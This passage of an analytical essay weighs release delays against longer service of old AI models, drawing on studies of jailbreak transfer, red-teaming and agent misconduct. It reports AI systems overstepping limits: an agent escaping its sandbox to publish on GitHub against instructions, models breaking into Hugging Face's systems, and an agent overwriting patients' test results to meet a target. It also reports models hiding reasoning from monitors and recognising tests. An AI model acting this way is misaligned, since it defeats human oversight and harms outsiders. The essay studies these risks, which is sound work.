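Testing by staff quickly runs into this limit. If 1,000 employees each had 50 conversations a day with a new model for a month, they would have 1.5 million in total. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would appear about 15 times. One that occurs once in 10 million would probably not appear at all, but it would occur about ten times on the first day of release if the public had 100 million conversations that day. Employees of an AI company are also unlike the public. Few are children, and few will ask the model for advice in the middle of a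 crisis.

Some faults may stay hidden because the model can recognize when it is being tested. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from a real user. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. It labelled replayed conversations as tests at close to the rate for real ones, which makes them better evidence of how a model will behave. More worryingly, the employees who spoke to Mills said that the most advanced internal models hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If they are right, a longer wait before release could make a company more confident in a model without revealing much more about it.

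Waiting is therefore most useful for catching faults that are fairly common, show up in ordinary use and that the model doesn't conceal. It helps much less with rare disasters, which a company has to look for deliberately.

### Staff use already carries risk

Letting employees use the model is the best way to find faults that depend on real tools and colleagues. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when the company did this with a model designed to work alone for long periods.

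In one case the model was trying to find a faster way to train a small language model, a task on which outside researchers compete in public. It was told to post its results only to Slack, but it followed the competition's instructions to submit them on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and published its work. Earlier models had given up on that step. In another case the model broke a forbidden action into steps that each looked acceptable.

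OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behaviour. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole task. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and those they missed were minor. The company then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

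OpenAI takes this as support for releasing models in steps, because no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything. The argument is sound but incomplete, because the same episode shows that early use can cause harm that is hard to undo. OpenAI closed the public submission quickly, but other competitors had already seen the method and used it. The harm was trivial this time, but closing the page would have been just as ineffective if the model had published customers' data or a working attack.

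In a more serious case in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their isolation during an internal cybersecurity test and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to 日本時事新聞, the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Delaying release, even indefinitely, would not have prevented the break-in.

A frontier model that staff are using can affect outsiders who never agreed to test it. This is an important difference from Debian, where someone who installs unstable accepts a risk to their own computer, and a faulty photo organiser doesn't act by itself.

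Researchers raised the issue well before these incidents. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found hardly any governance of models that companies use only internally. It examined more than 20 legal texts and concluded that in most of them "deploy" could be read to include internal use, so regulators might not need new laws to act. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists insider misuse and concentration of power within the companies among the dangers, and recommends that developers report specific information about internal models to regulators and the public.

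Delaying a release also prolongs internal use, unless the company restricts that too. The effect on public safety depends on whether the model does more damage when used by a few thousand closely monitored employees with access to sensitive systems or by millions of customers with narrower access. OpenAI monitors all staff use of its frontier models, which should help. But employees can also use the model to develop the next one, so delaying a release doesn't necessarily slow the technology.

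### Reasons to keep serving an old model, and reasons not to

Public debate in 2026 has mostly been about how fast companies should develop and release new models. Few people seem to have asked whether serving old models for longer would make anyone safer, although arguments from that debate and from software also apply to this question.

One reason to keep an old model is that people know how it behaves. Customers have built checks around its weak points, and outside researchers have had time to study it. But Williams and colleagues found that, in the typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more while a single model was in service than it changed from one model to the next. Users had changed what they asked, and OpenAI had updated the system prompt. The largest changes still came with new models. Longer service would therefore protect customers from occasional big jumps but not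 from ordinary drift, so they would still need to monitor the old model.

An old model is usually less capable, which limits the damage it can do. The models that gave up when they met a restriction were safer in that situation than the one that spent an hour getting past it. This argument is strongest for tasks the old model already does well. The imaginary insurer can sort its claims with a model that can't find security holes in computer networks.

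However, attackers can study a model that stays the same. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) tested how well jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, carry over between four generations of Google's open-weight Gemma models. Only 1.4% to 7.9% of the prompts that produced harmful content from one generation also did so with another. Replacing a model therefore makes most of an attacker's existing jailbreaks useless, while a model supported for three years would remain vulnerable to them unless the provider kept updating the filters.

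The attacker can build a new collection of jailbreaks, though. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used an attacking model, with no human expert involved, to look for jailbreaks in three Claude models. The attacking model found them in a campaign that took days, and successful attacks usually worked within the first one or two steps. A new model may therefore delay a determined attacker by only days. Frequent replacement is a weak defence by itself, and how quickly the provider updates its filters probably matters more.

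In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* described a "defender's window", a short period in which people who protect computer systems can use advanced AI to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have equally good tools. Defenders lose part of that period for as long as they have only old models.

This objection applies more to delay than to longer service, because a security team can use the newest model while an insurer stays on an old one. Delay can also be selective. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) mentions gradual release and access limited to approved users as alternatives to releasing a model to everyone at once. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives vetted defenders more capable tools than the public gets. A company could combine such early access with a longer wait for everyone else, provided its vetting worked.

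### Do newer models behave better?

The published comparisons don't show that new models are always safer than the ones before them, or always less safe. If they were always safer, keeping an old model would nearly always be a mistake.

Resistance to jailbreaks has often improved. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 jailbreak methods on eight GPT models and four Llama models and found that the methods generally succeeded less often on newer models. Smaller models sometimes resisted better than larger ones, but only because they couldn't follow the complicated instructions in the attacks.

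Newer models aren't always more resistant, however. Attacks succeeded 19% of the time against Gemma 2, 34% against Gemma 3 and 12% against Gemma 4. The experiment had only three runs per model, so the rise and fall could partly be chance, although Gemma 3 did worst in every run. Among the Claude models, Fable 5 was markedly more resistant than Opus 4.8, but Fable 5.1 lost most of that gain, so customers can't assume that a small update is safe.

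Whether a newer model is safer also depends on the kind of attack. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that attacks on GPT models succeeded 8% more often with the newer release. Text-only attacks became slightly less successful, as the *JailMeter* results would suggest, but attacks that included images succeeded 18% more often. Success rates also rose for Claude but fell for Pixtral and Qwen. Claude was still the safest of the four families and Pixtral the most dangerous, and *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) found the same order with later models. For a customer worried about misuse, the choice of company may matter more than the choice between its old and new models.

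Newer models write better code on average. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) compared successive models in seven families and found that in every family the newest one more often wrote code that both worked and was secure at the first attempt. Security didn't always improve as fast as the ability to write working code, and the newest proprietary models got worse at avoiding one common weakness, reading past the end of a block of memory. Still, a company that keeps a coding model such as GPT-5.3-Codex for a year will probably miss out on successors that write safer programs.

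The results for agents are the most mixed. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 40 tasks in which the honest result would miss a target. In one, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. One model treated the blood test results of the other 25 as "data entry errors" and overwrote them. Each task had two versions, one that required the result and one that only made it attractive. Four AI models scored the agents' conduct, and no model scored itself.

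| Family | Versions compared | Misconduct, older model | Misconduct, newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 4.1 and 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% |
| GPT | 5.1 and 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% |
| Qwen, small | 3-30B and 3.6-27B | 39.2% | 43.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 0905 and 2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% |
| Claude Opus | 4.5 and 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| GLM | 4.6 and 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% |
| MiniMax M | 2 and 2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% |
| Qwen, large | 3-Max and 3.6-Max-Preview | 35.4% | 28.8% |
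| Gemini Pro | 3.0 and 3.1 | 55.6% | 43.8% |

Only the increases for Grok and GPT are too large to be explained by chance. For GLM, MiniMax and Gemini, the misconduct clearly became less serious on average, though the change in its frequency was inconclusive. The tasks are artificial and deliberately tempting, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often an agent would misbehave at work. They are better evidence of whether misconduct rose or fell between the models in each pair, because both models had the same tasks.

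A business using GPT-5.1 as an agent thus had some reason to keep using it for as long as OpenAI served it, while one using Gemini 3.0 Pro had some reason to switch. None of these comparisons covers sycophancy, the fault at the centre of the GPT-4o dispute, so they don't show whether GPT-4o's successors are less sycophantic.

Customers therefore need to compare the two models on their own tasks, which requires the old one to stay available for a while after the new one is released, but not for years.

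### How often should a provider update?

A small calculation can show how the two kinds of risk trade off. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose each update introduces faults that do A = 36 units of harm before the provider and its customers deal with them. Meanwhile, people discover r = 2 faults a month in the model already in service, and each does h = 1 unit of harm a month until the next update removes it. If updates come every T months, a newly discovered fault waits T/2 months on average. The expected harm per month is then:

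H(T) = A/T + rhT/2

The first part shrinks as updates become rarer and the second part grows. They balance, and the total is lowest, when:

T = √(2A/rh)

With these numbers, the best interval is six months. Now suppose the provider also repairs 75% of known faults immediately, with filters or other narrow fixes, and leaves the rest for the next update.

| Months between updates | Harm from new faults | Known faults, no fixes | Total, no fixes | Known faults, 75% fixed | Total, 75% fixed |
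|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 3 | 15 | 0.75 | 12.75 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | **12** | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 12 | 3 | 12 | 15 | 3 | **6** |
| 24 | 1.5 | 24 | 25.5 | 6 | 7.5 |

With fixes, the best interval between model replacements doubles from six months to a year, and total harm halves. Without fixes, keeping the same model for two years would cause more harm than replacing it every three months. A three-year interval, about as long as Debian's own security team supports a release, would be best only if the provider promptly repaired about 97% of known faults.

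The fixes must also be safe. At 75%, the provider makes 1.5 fixes a month. If each fix caused 4 units of harm through regressions, that would add 6 units a month and bring the yearly schedule back to 12, the same as updating every six months with no fixes.

The calculation can also include delay before release. If three months of testing removes three-quarters of the harm from each update, A falls from 36 to 9. The contents of the new version are settled before testing begins, as in a Debian freeze, so the fix for a fault discovered during those three months has to wait for the following version. Every known fault therefore lasts three months longer.

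| | Best interval without testing | Harm per month | Best interval with three months of testing | Harm per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fixes | 6 months | 12 | 3 months | 12 |
| 75% of known faults fixed | 12 months | 6 | 6 months | 4.5 |

In this example, the extra testing cuts the harm by a quarter with fixes but achieves nothing without them, because customers then live with known faults while the testing goes on. In both cases, testing makes each update less dangerous, which favors updating more often. Delay before release and longer service are therefore partial substitutes, and a company that tests its new models thoroughly has less reason to keep customers on old ones.

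The real values of A, r and h are unknown and would differ between customers. For the insurer, A could be large, because its staff have learned where the old model goes wrong. For someone who asks ChatGPT for recipes, A would be close to zero. The harm from each known fault may also grow as more attackers learn about it, which would favour shorter intervals. If a new model behaves better, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in the agent tests, an update could reduce harm from the first day.

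Averages are also a poor guide to catastrophic risk. If a new model helped someone shut down a power grid, fixing the model three months later would not undo the harm. For dangers like this, whether to release a model matters far more than how often to update it, and a company should make the release decision separately.

### When rivals don't slow down

A company that delays a model risks losing customers to one that doesn't. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman raised the possibility of a voluntary pause coordinated with other laboratories at a staff meeting in September. Siddiqui thought agreement could be difficult to reach. The following month, OpenAI called for laboratories to act jointly, with governments changing the incentives and helping to check compliance. Its proposal would help rivals trust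 each other, but it would also suit a company that had already decided to slow down and didn't want to lose business.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra without an agreement, so competition hasn't prevented all delay, but it may have kept the delays short. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training, partly because of early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity risk. GPT-6 Astra was on the market by 11 September. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the safeguards add an average of 20% to the computing needed for some parts of training. A rival without them could use that capacity to build a better model.

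A delay by one company can reduce harm even if some of its customers leave. In another invented example, a company has 100 customers. A hurried release would do each of them 10 units of harm, a well-tested one 4, and a careless rival's model 16. If nobody leaves, the delay reduces total harm from 1,000 units to 400. If 30 customers switch to the rival, the total is 760. The delay increases total harm only if more than 50 customers switch. If the rival's model is no more harmful than the company's hurried release, the delay cannot increase total harm, however many customers switch.

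Delay helps less against harm that a single release anywhere could cause. Criminals who want a tool for breaking into company networks, for example, need only one supplier. A cautious company that holds back its model therefore gains time until its least cautious competitor catches up. Defenders can use that time to repair their systems, but only if they already have access to a model that finds the weaknesses.

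Longer service puts a company at much less of a disadvantage than delaying release does. The company can sell its newest model to everyone who wants it and keep an old one for everyone else. Some customers may choose the company for that reason, as GitHub evidently hoped when it offered them a model for a year. The main drawback is that old models take up computing capacity. In September, demand for Astra left OpenAI so short of capacity that it temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan.

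A company could therefore open a slow channel without waiting for its rivals. For the same reason, the channel would do little about the dangers that worry the employees who spoke to Mills. The company would still train its strongest models and its staff would still use them, and competitors would have no more reason to slow down. Customers on the old model would face fewer surprises from their own supplier, but an attacker using another company's newest model could still target them.
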